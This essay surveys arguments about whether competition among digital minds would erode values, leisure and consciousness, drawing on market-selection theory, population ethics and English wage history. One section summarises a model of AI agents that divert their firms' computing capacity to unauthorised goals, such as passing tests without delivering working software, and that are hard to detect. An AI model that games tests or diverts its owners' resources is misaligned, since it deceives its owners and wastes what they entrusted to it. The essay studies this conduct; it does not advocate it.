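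In the milder of Bostrom's two ways of being outcompeted, a lineage's share shrinks but the lineage doesn't die out. A leisured lineage that only wants to enjoy itself loses nothing it values this way. If it wants the universe to contain a lot of music, however, shrinking to a 1% share is a heavy loss, because the other 99% could have been musical too. In the blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson wrote that anyone content to pursue their present values with their present means must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour.

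The milder defeat could turn into extinction when growth stops. No economy could multiply five billion billion times on one planet, and once everything is owned, one lineage can gain only what another gives up. The leisured lineage can still keep its property. If it owns a sunny valley and spends only the rent, it keeps the valley and its share stops falling. It loses the valley if it sells or mortgages it to pay for more leisure, or if a stronger neighbour takes it. Bostrom doubted that such minds could hold off their competitors in the long run. Whether they could depends partly on defensive advantage, which is how much easier it is to hold resources than to seize them.

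### Why patience might be what survives

Selling the valley is a sign of impatience. Economists who study markets have found that selection may remove impatience rather than any particular taste.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied traders who live forever. The traders differ in their discount factors (how much they value consumption next year compared with this year), their beliefs about how likely various events are, and their payoff functions (how much they enjoy different amounts of consumption, which determines how they feel about risk). Markets are complete, which means that for any event, a trader can buy a claim that pays out if it happens. Blume and Easley proved that survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on payoff functions.

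Their working paper *The Market Organism* (2006) gives an exact rule for the simple case in which the traders don't learn and the same odds apply every year:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The error in a trader's beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler distance, the sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible events, where p is an event's true probability and q is the probability she gives it. It is zero when her beliefs are right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero.

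A more patient trader can survive despite wrong beliefs if her error is small enough. For example, in a market where people bet on a fair coin, one trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and knows that the coin is fair, so her index is −0.041. Another has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks that heads has a 55% chance, so her index is −0.025. The second trader survives and the first vanishes. If the second had thought heads had a 65% chance, her index would have been −0.067 and she would have vanished instead.

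The leisured lineage loses for the same reason as an impatient trader. In the simplest version of the model, a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 consumes 2% of her wealth each year, and one with a discount factor of 0.96 consumes 4%. If they start with equal wealth and both have correct beliefs, the patient trader is about 30,000 times richer after 500 years, whether she is saving for an opera house or for a trillion copies of herself. This seriously challenges the bleak forecast, which assumes that selection would remove the taste for opera.

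Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, had already drawn a similar lesson from an earlier paper by Blume and Easley, and predicted that future minds would be very patient and risk-averse, with accurate beliefs. The later result supports his predictions about patience and accuracy, but when markets are complete, minds no longer need to be risk-averse to survive.

These results may not carry over to digital minds, for several reasons. The traders never reproduce or look for work, and Blume and Easley stress in a survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), that their theory is economic and has no good counterpart to genetic inheritance. The proof also requires a limit on total resources, and may fail if they grow too fast. When markets are incomplete, payoff functions can affect survival after all. Markets for copied labour might well be incomplete, since a penniless copy could struggle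 to insure herself against her profession becoming obsolete. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, also found a counterexample to the theorem covering traders who learn and have different discount factors, though the simple rule above has a separate proof.

Even among firms, competition can eliminate those that maximise profits. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that only firms that behave as if they were maximising profits survive competition. Blume and Easley's survey describes a reply by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who modelled firms that maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends. In their model, such a firm is almost certain to fail eventually, while firms following other rules have some chance of surviving forever. After a long time, nearly all the surviving firms would be ones that had not maximised profits.

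### Competing now and enjoying later

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a general case for patience. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and fend off rivals now, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who hopes to fill the universe with happy people will put off making people happy and expand as hard as a neighbour who hopes to fill it with copies of himself, because otherwise he would take everything.

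Christiano argued that if minds could plan over centuries and copy their values exactly, selection would favour those who care what the world is like in a thousand years over those who mainly care what happens to themselves this year. He thought this hasn't happened in nature because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so the ones that spread are those with an immediate urge to eat, fight and breed. Humans plan a little better, but their children don't reliably share their values. He expected a future shaped by this selection to be more altruistic than the present. By his own standards, he thought it might be ten times worse than a world run entirely on his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

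Shulman had applied the same reasoning to space in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. A Eudaimonian probe needs to carry extra instructions to start creating happy lives once colonisation is over. Shulman guessed that these might take up a billionth of the probe's memory and slow it by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the differences that luck would produce. And since the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, the race must end before such a small difference in speed could matter. Hanson replied that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control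 into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

In the example of the two lineages, the music lovers could reinvest everything for 500 years and still hold half of all wealth. If growth then ended and they began to spend their whole return, their yearly spending on leisure would be about 960 times what it would have been on the original plan. If growth never ended, their share would shrink as soon as they began to spend, so they could keep it only by never spending on music.

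Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that altruists who plan strategically might stay competitive, so selection need not wipe altruism out. But he doubts that caring about the distant future gives them much of an advantage over people who are just as strategic about the near future. Companies and rich people already have strong influence over governments, and he doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. If altruists tried to shape advanced AI, rich egoists would also be investing in the companies building it. Egoists may also be patient, since someone who expects to live for billions of years has a selfish reason to care what happens in a million years.

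That last objection seems the strongest. Even if selection favours patience, a patient agent can still be selfish, cruel or devoted to making paperclips. The patience argument shows that good values needn't lose ground, but gives no reason to expect them to gain any. Tomasik guesses that the long-run balance of power between egoists and altruists will be roughly what it is among today's elites, partly because he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change. He expects agents who can help each other to keep cooperating, and past societies and living species give more direct evidence on that question. He is less sure that anyone will keep caring about the powerless.

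The plan to enjoy things later also depends on secure property. If attackers have the advantage, Eudaimonians who stop to build happy worlds will lose those worlds to Locusts who kept building weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a talk whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones even after people have learned to make AI do what they want. One reader replied that ignoring the locusts might lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and wanted serious precautions unless defence in space is clearly easier than attack.

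Values must also stay stable. Tomasik notes that human values have drifted a great deal in recent times and that selection caused little of this drift. He argues in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that agents with long-term goals have a strong incentive to keep those goals fixed, but that this looks very hard in a complicated and chaotic world.

Waiting makes a taste harder to preserve. A music lover who postpones all music behaves like a rival who has no interest in it, so selection does nothing to preserve her taste. Assadi compares unused goals to the feet that the ancestors of whales lost once they lived in the sea. If a lineage makes ten generations of copies a year, and one mind in a thousand loses her love of music for good in each generation, fewer than 1% still have it after 500 years, even though the lineage has kept half of all wealth. Error-correcting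 codes could make the loss far smaller, though they can't stop a mind from changing as she learns. At a loss rate of one in a billion per generation, practically every mind would still love music.

### Agents that divert resources to their own ends

In the models so far, the minds spend their own money. An AI agent that works for a firm spends the firm's money, and it may have aims that the owner doesn't share. One might hope that competition would eliminate agents with such aims.

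Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software that the tests were meant to check. The owner understands the agent's motives but can't directly control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the split that maximises

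(expected share of profit that people keep) × (profit from useful work) + (proxy score from diverted capacity)

where the proxy score measures the apparent achievement that the owner doesn't value.

Prices limit how much capacity the agent diverts. When agents divert a lot, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms also want fewer human engineers, so wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful work becomes more profitable. In Pinter's numerical example, if agents diverted half of all capacity, another unit of useful work would be worth 74% more than if they diverted none. Since the agent cares somewhat about profit, it has a reason to return to useful work.

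But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter mentions the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents harmed another company, as a reminder that this can happen. A disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the agent's proxy score. The more likely a disaster looks, the less reason agents have to do useful work and the more they divert, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. In the example, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of capacity, with a 14% risk of disaster, or about 87%, with disaster almost certain. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion.

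Owners could pay to check on their agents, but this doesn't always help. If every firm checks more, useful capacity grows, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the incentive to divert. Pinter found that welfare can rise if firms together shift some spending from new AI capacity to checking.

His model can't directly show whether markets would remove such agents, because all its agents have the same fixed objective. He contrasts it with recent papers by Ely and Szentes and by Chassang, which let selection act on the objective. His numbers can still be used to estimate how strong the selection would be. In the low-diversion equilibrium, a firm whose agent diverts 3% of its capacity loses only about 1% of its profit. If firms reinvest their profits and an honest agent earns 10% a year, the diverting agent earns 9.9%. Starting from half of the total, firms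 with diverting agents would still hold 39% after 500 years. Competition would remove diverting agents much faster if owners could recognise an honest agent and switch to it, but a diverting agent that is good at passing tests would be hard to tell from an honest one.

In the high-diversion equilibrium, a firm that switched to an honest agent would roughly double its profit before any disaster. It would still expect to lose about 98% of that profit to disaster, because the danger comes from other firms' agents. Switching gives the firm no lasting advantage if a disaster ruins it along with its rivals.

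Pinter shows that an agent that cares only slightly about its proxy score may divert no capacity at all, because it values useful work more. Its firm then earns exactly what it would with a loyal agent, so competition can't select between the two. But if other agents began to divert capacity and disaster became more likely, useful work would be worth less, and the same agent might start to divert capacity too.

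## Thought experiments: would leisure and consciousness disappear, and would that be bad?

Growth rates do not show whether a mind enjoys its work or feels anything at all. In his essay on human evolution, Bostrom described two scenarios for how competition might affect conscious experience. He presented them as possibilities rather than predictions.

### The two scenarios

In the story of the *mindless outsourcers*, researchers gradually learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as language or planning, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, and some parts specialise in translating between standards. An emulated accountant then notices that she can rent arithmetic from a specialist firm for less than it costs to run her own. Later she rents language, and eventually an executive module that reads her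 goals and manages her life. A few minds keep doing their own thinking even though renting is cheaper, and competition slowly removes them. The remaining society could be cleverer and more intricate than anything alive today, yet contain nobody who has experiences.

The story needs all of the following to be true:

1. Engineers can divide a mind into parts that work with parts of other minds.
2. Renting a part costs less than running one's own, even after paying to communicate with it.
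3. The most efficient bundle of parts is nothing like a whole human mind.
4. The winning bundles are not conscious.
5. Nobody has the power to stop or tax the minds that outsource.

Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might have to fit its owner's language module, and that both might have to fit her executive module, in which case whole minds would remain the best package. Economists have a similar puzzle about firms, and Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does for itself whatever would cost more to arrange through the market. Suppose the accountant's own language faculty costs ten cents an hour to run and a rented one costs four. She would rent if explaining to the rented module what she wants to say cost another three cents, but would keep her own if it cost another eight, as it might when her thoughts are half-formed.

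In the second story, *all work and no fun*, minds stay whole and conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Only drab, repetitive work that improves some measure of output by a tiny amount still helps. This story requires much less new technology than the first. Fun only has to use more resources than it brings in, and some minds have to be willing to give it up. Those minds will then come to predominate, even if they grow only slightly faster than the others, unless someone intervenes.

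Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares such futures to a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because strands that kept only what copying required were faster to copy. The comparison doesn't quite fit digital minds, because Spiegelman gave his RNA everything it needed, whereas a mind in a market has to earn its resources and so can drop only what its customers don't pay for.

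### Whether consciousness earns its keep

If conscious experience makes digital minds better at useful work, or if every efficient general intelligence has it, competition will preserve it. But if it is a by-product of how human brains work and uses extra resources, minds designed without it will need fewer resources and will outcompete those that have it.

Human evolution gives some reason to hope that consciousness would survive. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a trait that uses that much energy rarely persists without some benefit. Experience was probably either useful or hard to separate from something useful. Bostrom replies that this may be true only of minds made of neurons. Nobody can copy one piece of a brain or send large amounts of data directly from one brain to another. When both become possible, a different design may work best.

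A commenter on Econlib suggested that engineers would keep an emulation's intellect and delete its self-awareness. Hanson replied that we don't know of any "self-awareness" part that engineers could remove while keeping the rest of the brain working. The commenter thought that people able to emulate a brain would surely understand it much better than we do. Hanson's point seems right for the earliest emulations, since engineers could make them without understanding how the whole brain thinks, but it gets weaker with each round of redesign. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expected that competition could easily produce minds less and less like brains, either because AI built from scratch takes over or emulations keep modifying themselves. He added that pleasure and pain might disappear, since an artificial agent might work better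 from an explicit list of what its goals are worth than from reward and punishment.

The main theories of consciousness disagree about what would be lost, and when. On global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, a thought is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Such broadcasting seems useful in any mind, and a group of rented modules might need it too, in which case consciousness could survive outsourcing or even reappear at the level of the group. It would be lost if the modules only ever communicated in pairs. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Noticing its own confusion helps a mind catch mistakes, but perhaps a firm could rent an outside checker to do this instead.

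According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure, not the program it runs. The theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect emulation of a conscious person. Other researchers think that only living things can be conscious. If either view is right, consciousness would disappear at upload, before competition could remove it, though on Tononi's theory a very different kind of chip could preserve it.

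We can't determine which theory is correct through economic reasoning. Customers pay for what a mind does, and Hanson noted in 1994 that a good emulation must act just as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain. Suppose two firms with equal costs sell identical legal advice at the same price, and only one employs conscious lawyers. Clients can't tell the difference, so both firms grow at the same rate and the proportion of conscious lawyers doesn't change. If the conscious lawyers cost 1% more to run, their share gradually shrinks without clients noticing. Asking the lawyers whether they are conscious wouldn't help, because they would all give the same answer. To make a forecast, we would need to know which processes are conscious and whether the most efficient minds would use them, and at present we know neither.

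An unconscious workforce also needn't be a catastrophe if somebody conscious owns it. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), compared robots without mental states to his toaster, which doesn't envy him, and concluded that humans could look forward to an extremely bright future. *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* makes the related point that the agents who create a society's wealth don't have to be the ones whose lives make it valuable, though today they are the same people. Bostrom himself allowed that robots without feelings could be a benefit on balance if they increased the resources available to everyone else. The disaster he describes therefore requires that the conscious owners also disappear, either by losing their property or by outsourcing themselves.

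### Whether play earns its keep

Fun might survive because it makes workers more productive. For example, a free weekend can help a lawyer work better afterwards. Curious people also find better methods, and sociable people learn from their colleagues.

But copying reduces the leisure that a given amount of work requires. *Superintelligence 18* notes that it would often be convenient to copy an emulation and turn the copy off later. Suppose an emulated lawyer spends a weekend in the mountains and then makes 1,000 copies, each of which starts work rested, works for ten hours and shuts down. That weekend supports 10,000 hours of work, whereas a human's might support 40. Almost every worker could remember a recent holiday even though holidays had become extremely rare. Curiosity could become rare too, because a firm that values it might outsource it to a specialist and leave everybody else incurious.

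Bostrom considered a different defence of play, that it could serve as a signal of ability. People dance, joke and throw parties, and their Pleistocene ancestors had plenty of "useless" habits too, so modern wealth can't be the whole explanation. Biologists explain many such habits as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so peahens prefer males that have one. Digital minds might likewise write poetry to prove that they had ability to spare.

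Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that can be copied don't need mates to reproduce. Second, digital minds might have easier ways to prove their quality. Lenders today look at bank statements more than Rolex watches, and in future an auditor could inspect a mind directly. Third, any signals that survive may be worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying huge amounts of property, and gangs fight to look tough.

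The point about mates seems the weakest, because people also show off to allies, customers and employers. Auditing is a much bigger threat to play, because an employer can test a lawyer by running a copy of her on last year's cases instead of judging her ability from displays such as poetry. Bostrom speculated in 2014 that humans are as cheerful as they are partly because cheerfulness signals health and good standing, so it too might disappear if there is no longer anyone to signal to.

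### The dispute between Hanson and Caplan

If the workers do remain conscious, Hanson expects their lives to be worth living. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, poor emulations work most of the time but need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or exhaustion. They could have excellent entertainment in their time off and a comfortable retirement. Most of their neighbours would be equally poor, so their poverty would bring little shame. Hanson has said that adding trillions of such lives to the billions of human ones sounds good to him.

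He also thinks that people reject this future too quickly. *Superintelligence 18* reprints his comparison of these people to parents tempted to disown a child for betraying their values. He advises such parents to study the child's life first and learn what the child enjoys and takes pride in. Foragers criticised how farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial society. On Econlib (2016), he told one horrified reader that the horror made sense only to people who shared a "strange conviction" about which creatures count.

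Hanson pointed out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replied that this would not comfort a middle-class parent whose child faced the same prospect. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites surveys showing that people who live in poverty do not romanticize it as some others do. That counts against nostalgia for subsistence, but it is weak evidence about emulations, because much of the misery of human poverty comes from hunger and disease.

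Caplan's main objection is that employers would copy only the most robot-like humans. Caplan (2016) expects that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. Morals and law aside, he thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that she doesn't know what they are capable of. With copying, she could find out by running a few dozen copies who must excel or die, then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they achieve less. As the economy grew, treating emulations nicely would cost more and more, and workers bred for docility would be no more likely to rebel than farm animals. He concludes that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality.

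Replying in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson agrees with Caplan that competition would favour whatever combination of people, training and working habits produced the most. He argues that the best evidence should therefore be the most productive people of today, and those he knows are nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Caplan had cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution, but *Caplan Debate Status* quotes him as accepting that slaves under the Soviets and Nazis normally had low productivity. Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

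Much of Hanson's forecast depends on whether emulations have ordinary human personalities. Caplan judged 80% of a sample of claims from Hanson's book to be wrong. Hanson reviewed Caplan's marks and put the figure at 63%, or 31% if emulations do have ordinary human personalities.

Neither Hanson nor Caplan has quite the evidence he needs. Hanson's sample is today's productive people, who can quit and who needed some independence to find a job, negotiate their pay and look after themselves. Somebody who copies workers doesn't need any of that from them, so the sample may make independence look more useful than it would be. Caplan assumes that docile workers would perform as well as others, which seems plausible for routine work but doubtful for management. Peter McCluskey pointed out in a comment on Caplan's post that a fast emulation whose human owner checks on it once a day works alone for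 three or four years between checks, about as long as sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. A firm whose managers couldn't use their own judgement for that long would probably lose to one whose managers could.

The two fears Caplan raises also work against each other. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he says that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and frightening them. So the better employers get at selecting for docility, the less reason they have to hurt anyone, and his argument supports a future of willing servants more than one of terrified ones. Neither outcome worries Caplan, who thinks emulations would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder and calls his scenario a great outcome.

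### Adding up the lives

Even if each of these lives is slightly good, it is unclear whether a vast number of them makes a good world. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that some attractive principles lead to what he called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any world full of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. A Malthusian economy of digital minds could be the closest thing to a real example.

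Three views in population ethics give different verdicts on it. Suppose each life has a welfare score, where zero means that living is neither better nor worse than never having existed. The *total view* adds up the scores. The *average view* divides that sum by the number of lives. The *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed amount from every life before adding, so that a new life counts as an improvement only if its score is above that amount, here set at 5. In this table the sums are in trillions:

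| World | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only: 10 billion people at 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Comfortable: the same people, plus 1 trillion digital minds at 20 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 15.45 |
| Crowded: the same people, plus 10 trillion digital minds at 1 | 10.5 | 1.05 | −39.55 |

The total view ranks the crowded world above the one with only humans, while the other two views rank it last. But on these numbers, all three rank the comfortable world above the crowded one, so even a person who holds the total view needn't welcome Malthusian competition. Her choice depends on whether the resources that keep one mind at 20 could instead keep more than twenty minds at 1. If the crowded world had 100 trillion digital minds, its total would be 100.5, and she would have to prefer it.

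A person about to be copied may naturally hold something like the average view. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he has no wish for more of himself but wants the largest possible proportion of his future selves to be happy. Applied to whole populations, though, the average view has an ugly consequence. If ten billion people live in agony at −100, adding ten billion more at −90 raises the average to −95, so creating them counts as an improvement.

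The critical-level view can also imply that adding lives of agony is better than adding lives barely worth living. If the critical level is 5, adding ten trillion lives at 1 makes the world worse by 40 trillion, while adding 100 billion lives of agony at −100 makes it worse by only 10.5 trillion. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* that every theory designed to avoid the repugnant conclusion has consequences that are even harder to believe, so the intuition against that conclusion is among the best candidates for revision.

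He also defends a two-step argument. With the numbers above, it starts with ten billion humans at 50. The first step raises them all to 51 and adds ten trillion minds at 1. Nobody is worse off, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement. The second step moves everyone to 2. This also looks like an improvement, because the total and the average both nearly double and inequality vanishes, but it leaves everyone with a life barely worth living.

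The world after the first step is roughly the one Hanson forecasts, where humans live well on their investments and copies just get by. Anyone who thinks it worse than the present has to explain what is wrong with adding worthwhile lives when nobody is made worse off. One good answer is that the crowded world uses sunlight and matter that could have supported the comfortable world. That makes the crowded world a wasted opportunity, but it doesn't make it worse than having no digital minds.

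The total view may also be very demanding for humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from resources than others lose that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. They cite Parfit's point that although a life millions of times better than ours is hard to imagine, a population millions of times larger is not. Hanson's tiny emulation used four cents of electricity a day, so the $20 a day that might keep a human in modest comfort would power 500 like her. Each would live 260 days for every human day, giving them 130,000 days of experience in total. Even if each of those days were worth only a fiftieth of a human day, together they would be worth 2,600 human days. Including the cost of hardware would reduce that figure, but hardware would have to be very expensive to reverse the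 result.

### Misery and contentment by design

These calculations treat the workers' welfare as fixed, but in an economy of digital minds someone would choose it. Bostrom argued in 2014 that owners could adjust their workers' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, so we can't tell from the workers' hours or pay how they would feel. In an unregulated economy, owners would pick whichever mood was most productive. Humans report an average happiness of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in surveys, which is mildly encouraging, but a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified minds in virtual offices.

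Bostrom thought life could be close to paradise if the best mood for work is joyful eagerness. If it is an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, life could be far worse than in the farming societies Malthus had in mind. He pictured someone running flat out on a steep treadmill, with no break until she dies in 49 years. Hanson also worried that pirates who stole a single copy of an emulation could run millions of copies and torture each one to make it work.

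In a world of barely good lives, a small share of very bad ones can outweigh the good. If 1% of ten trillion minds live at −100 and the rest at 1, the suffering outweighs all the good in the other 99%. If the comfortable trillion had 1% at −100 and the rest at 20, the suffering would cancel only about a twentieth of the good. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, not that they will. He also discusses David Benatar, who believes it would be better if there were no more conscious life. On Benatar's view, the one with mindless outsourcers would be the better of Bostrom's two futures.

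A different problem is whether contented workers would have good lives. Suppose two lawyers both love drafting contracts for fourteen hours a day. One came to love the work over many years, while a developer designed the other to love it. If all that matters is pleasure or getting what one wants, both have excellent lives. If a good life needs friendship and play, both are missing something important, however happy they are. Someone who cares about self-direction might object only to the second lawyer's life, because another person chose her desires to suit a business plan. Bostrom accepts that an economy of constantly pleased workers might still be deeply objectionable on grounds like these. Sotala describes how people could reach a similar state without any employer. A person adjusts her brain on a bad day to feel slightly better all the time, and then a further small adjustment no longer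 seems so strange.

Asking the workers whether their lives are worth living would give us weaker evidence than asking today's lawyer. Hanson's original lawyer agrees to a copy only if she thinks its life would be worth living, but Hanson also expected selection to favour minds who value life even when it is hard. If lenders keep funding copies of whoever agrees, nearly all workers will eventually be people who agree, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Bostrom's suggested escape hatch, which lets a mind choose death if life becomes permanently unbearable, has the same problem, because the population would fill up with minds that never use it. This isn't a decisive objection to the workers' testimony, since evolution made humans cling to life too, and most of us still trust our own judgement that our lives are worth living.

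The most hopeful reply is that happiness may take few resources. In *turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009), McCluskey sees no reason why living at the limit of one's resources should mean a life barely worth living. A software mind with just enough computing power to run could be designed to be very happy with it. If the ten trillion minds in the crowded world had a score of 19, the total would be 190.5 and the critical-level sum about 140. The crowded world would then be far better than the comfortable one on both the total and critical-level views, and worse only on the average view. Beautiful surroundings might also take few resources. Hanson said in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18* that poor emulations could live in what we would see as luxury, and another reader answered that this would last only as long as the luxury didn't distract them from work.

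The same condition applies to happiness in general. If a happy mind and a miserable one do equally good work at equal cost, they multiply equally fast, so competition would eliminate neither happiness nor misery. Minds would keep whatever mood the first designers chose.

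## The record of past societies and living species

Farming societies before the industrial revolution are the closest humans have come to a Malthusian economy, and their wage accounts, tax rolls and graves let historians check Malthus's predictions. Other species have lived under harsher competition for much longer. But none of these populations could copy a trained adult in a few minutes, so their experience applies only partly to digital minds.

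### Technology and income before industry

In Malthus's theory, a better plough makes people richer only until their numbers catch up. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive this from a small model in which each child has one parent and parents spend a fixed share of their income on children:

surviving children per adult = share of income spent on children × income ÷ cost of a child

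The population stops changing when each adult has one surviving child, so

long-run income = cost of a child ÷ share of income spent on children

Technology does not appear in the formula. If a child costs 2 and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, income settles at 10 whether they use wooden or iron ploughs. Iron ploughs support a larger population at the same income.

So income can settle well above bare survival if parents spend a lot on themselves. A digital mind's equivalent of a child is a copy. If selection raised the share of income that minds spend on copies from 20% to 95%, long-run income in this example would fall from 10 to 2.1, barely more than the cost of a copy.

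Testing whether technology raised population is hard because a larger population also has more inventors. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the date when each region took up farming as a stand-in for its later technology. Regions that started early had longer to develop writing, metalwork and transport, and by the year 1000 they had more of all three. An early start might still reflect a hidden advantage of the people who lived there, so the economists also predicted each region's starting date from the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that it happened to have in prehistory.

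Across 147 countries, 1% more years of farming went with a population about 1.1% denser in 1500, after allowing for land quality, latitude, continent and access to water. The method based on wild species gave about 2.1% for the 96 countries with data. In the 31 countries with income figures for 1500, 1% more years of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% more income per person, and 1% better land went with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% more income per person. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

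With only 31 countries, though, the margin of error on the 0.16% extends above 0.4%, so better technology may have made people somewhat richer. The income figures, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, are also shaky. If he filled gaps by assuming that all early societies were about equally poor, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor gave less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure, and then more weight to populous countries. The largest estimate for 1500 was 0.28%, still far below the effect on population. The data support Malthus's claim that technology mostly produced more people, but they don't rule out some improvement in living standards.

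### English wages and the Black Death

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, Clark (2005) traced what builders' wages could buy and found large swings but no trend before 1800. The largest swing followed the Black Death of 1348, which by one estimate shrank the population by 32%. More plagues followed, and by 1450 England had half as many people as in 1300.

Wages took decades to respond to the plague. The real wages of building craftsmen in southern England were still falling in the 1360s. But between 1270 and 1440 real wages rose by 161%, according to *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025). Then the population recovered and wages fell again. By 1630 population and wages were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that three centuries had brought no lasting gain in productivity. Clark's *Microbes and Markets* (2016)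 found that the economy became more efficient after the plague, but that this gain disappeared as the population grew back.

Some historians think England was already getting richer. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per person roughly tripled between 1270 and 1801. These historians reconcile that growth with flat day wages by arguing that medieval labourers worked far fewer days than later ones. Humphries and Weisdorf put the working year at 100 days in 1360 and nearly 350 in 1850.

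Clark and McComb (2021), in *Before the Dawn*, reply with evidence from employers who fed their workers and paid them less cash in return. A man who works 100 days a year has to live for 3.65 days on each day's pay, so a day's food can't cost him more than 27% of a day's wage. Between 1350 and 1602 it cost about 41%, much the same as in 1834. They also found that Exeter had 28 sellers of meat and fish to 13 bakers in 1377, and 171 to 110 in 1850, so medieval townspeople probably ate more meat relative to bread. By their figures, a farm labourer's daily wage bought about 50% more in the late fifteenth century than in the 1830s.

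The argument about food seems strong, but it relies on the same kind of records as the wage estimates. Claridge's *It's not just about the money* calls the evidence behind medieval wages problematic, and payments in grain and other goods are hard to value in cash. The dispute is mainly about the long-run trend, since both sides can accept that wages rose when workers became scarce.

But wages fell back to their old level slowly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling people's income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population needed either 115 or 356 years to make up half its losses, depending on how the researchers treated changes in the number of days worked. Two earlier studies found 107 and 431 years. When population responds this weakly to income, a society could live well above its old standard for centuries, as ancient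 Rome, Song China and Holland in its golden age may have done.

The same model shows how high wages can stay while technology improves:

log of long-run wage = productivity growth ÷ (importance of land × response of population) + a constant

In this model, Malthusian pressure on wages never stops, but modest productivity growth can offset it. The importance of land determines how much wages fall as the number of workers grows, and the response of population determines how much faster the population grows when incomes rise. Estimates for preindustrial England that allow for changes in days worked imply that productivity growth of 3% per decade would eventually double wages, compared with no growth, and that 6% would quadruple them.

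### How the equilibrium ended

Clark dates the end of technological stagnation to around 1640. Bouscasse and colleagues date it to 1600 and estimate that productivity then grew by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. This growth was slow by modern standards, but the population also responded slowly.

Land also became less important. Steam engines ran on coal, so the country no longer needed fields and woods to supply most of its energy. Before industry, 10% more workers would have lowered wages by about 5%, other things being equal. By 1860, the drop would have been about 2%. Productivity growth of 6% per decade, which would once have quadrupled wages in the long run, could now multiply them by 18. The population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, which held wages back for a long time but did not prevent the escape from Malthusian conditions.

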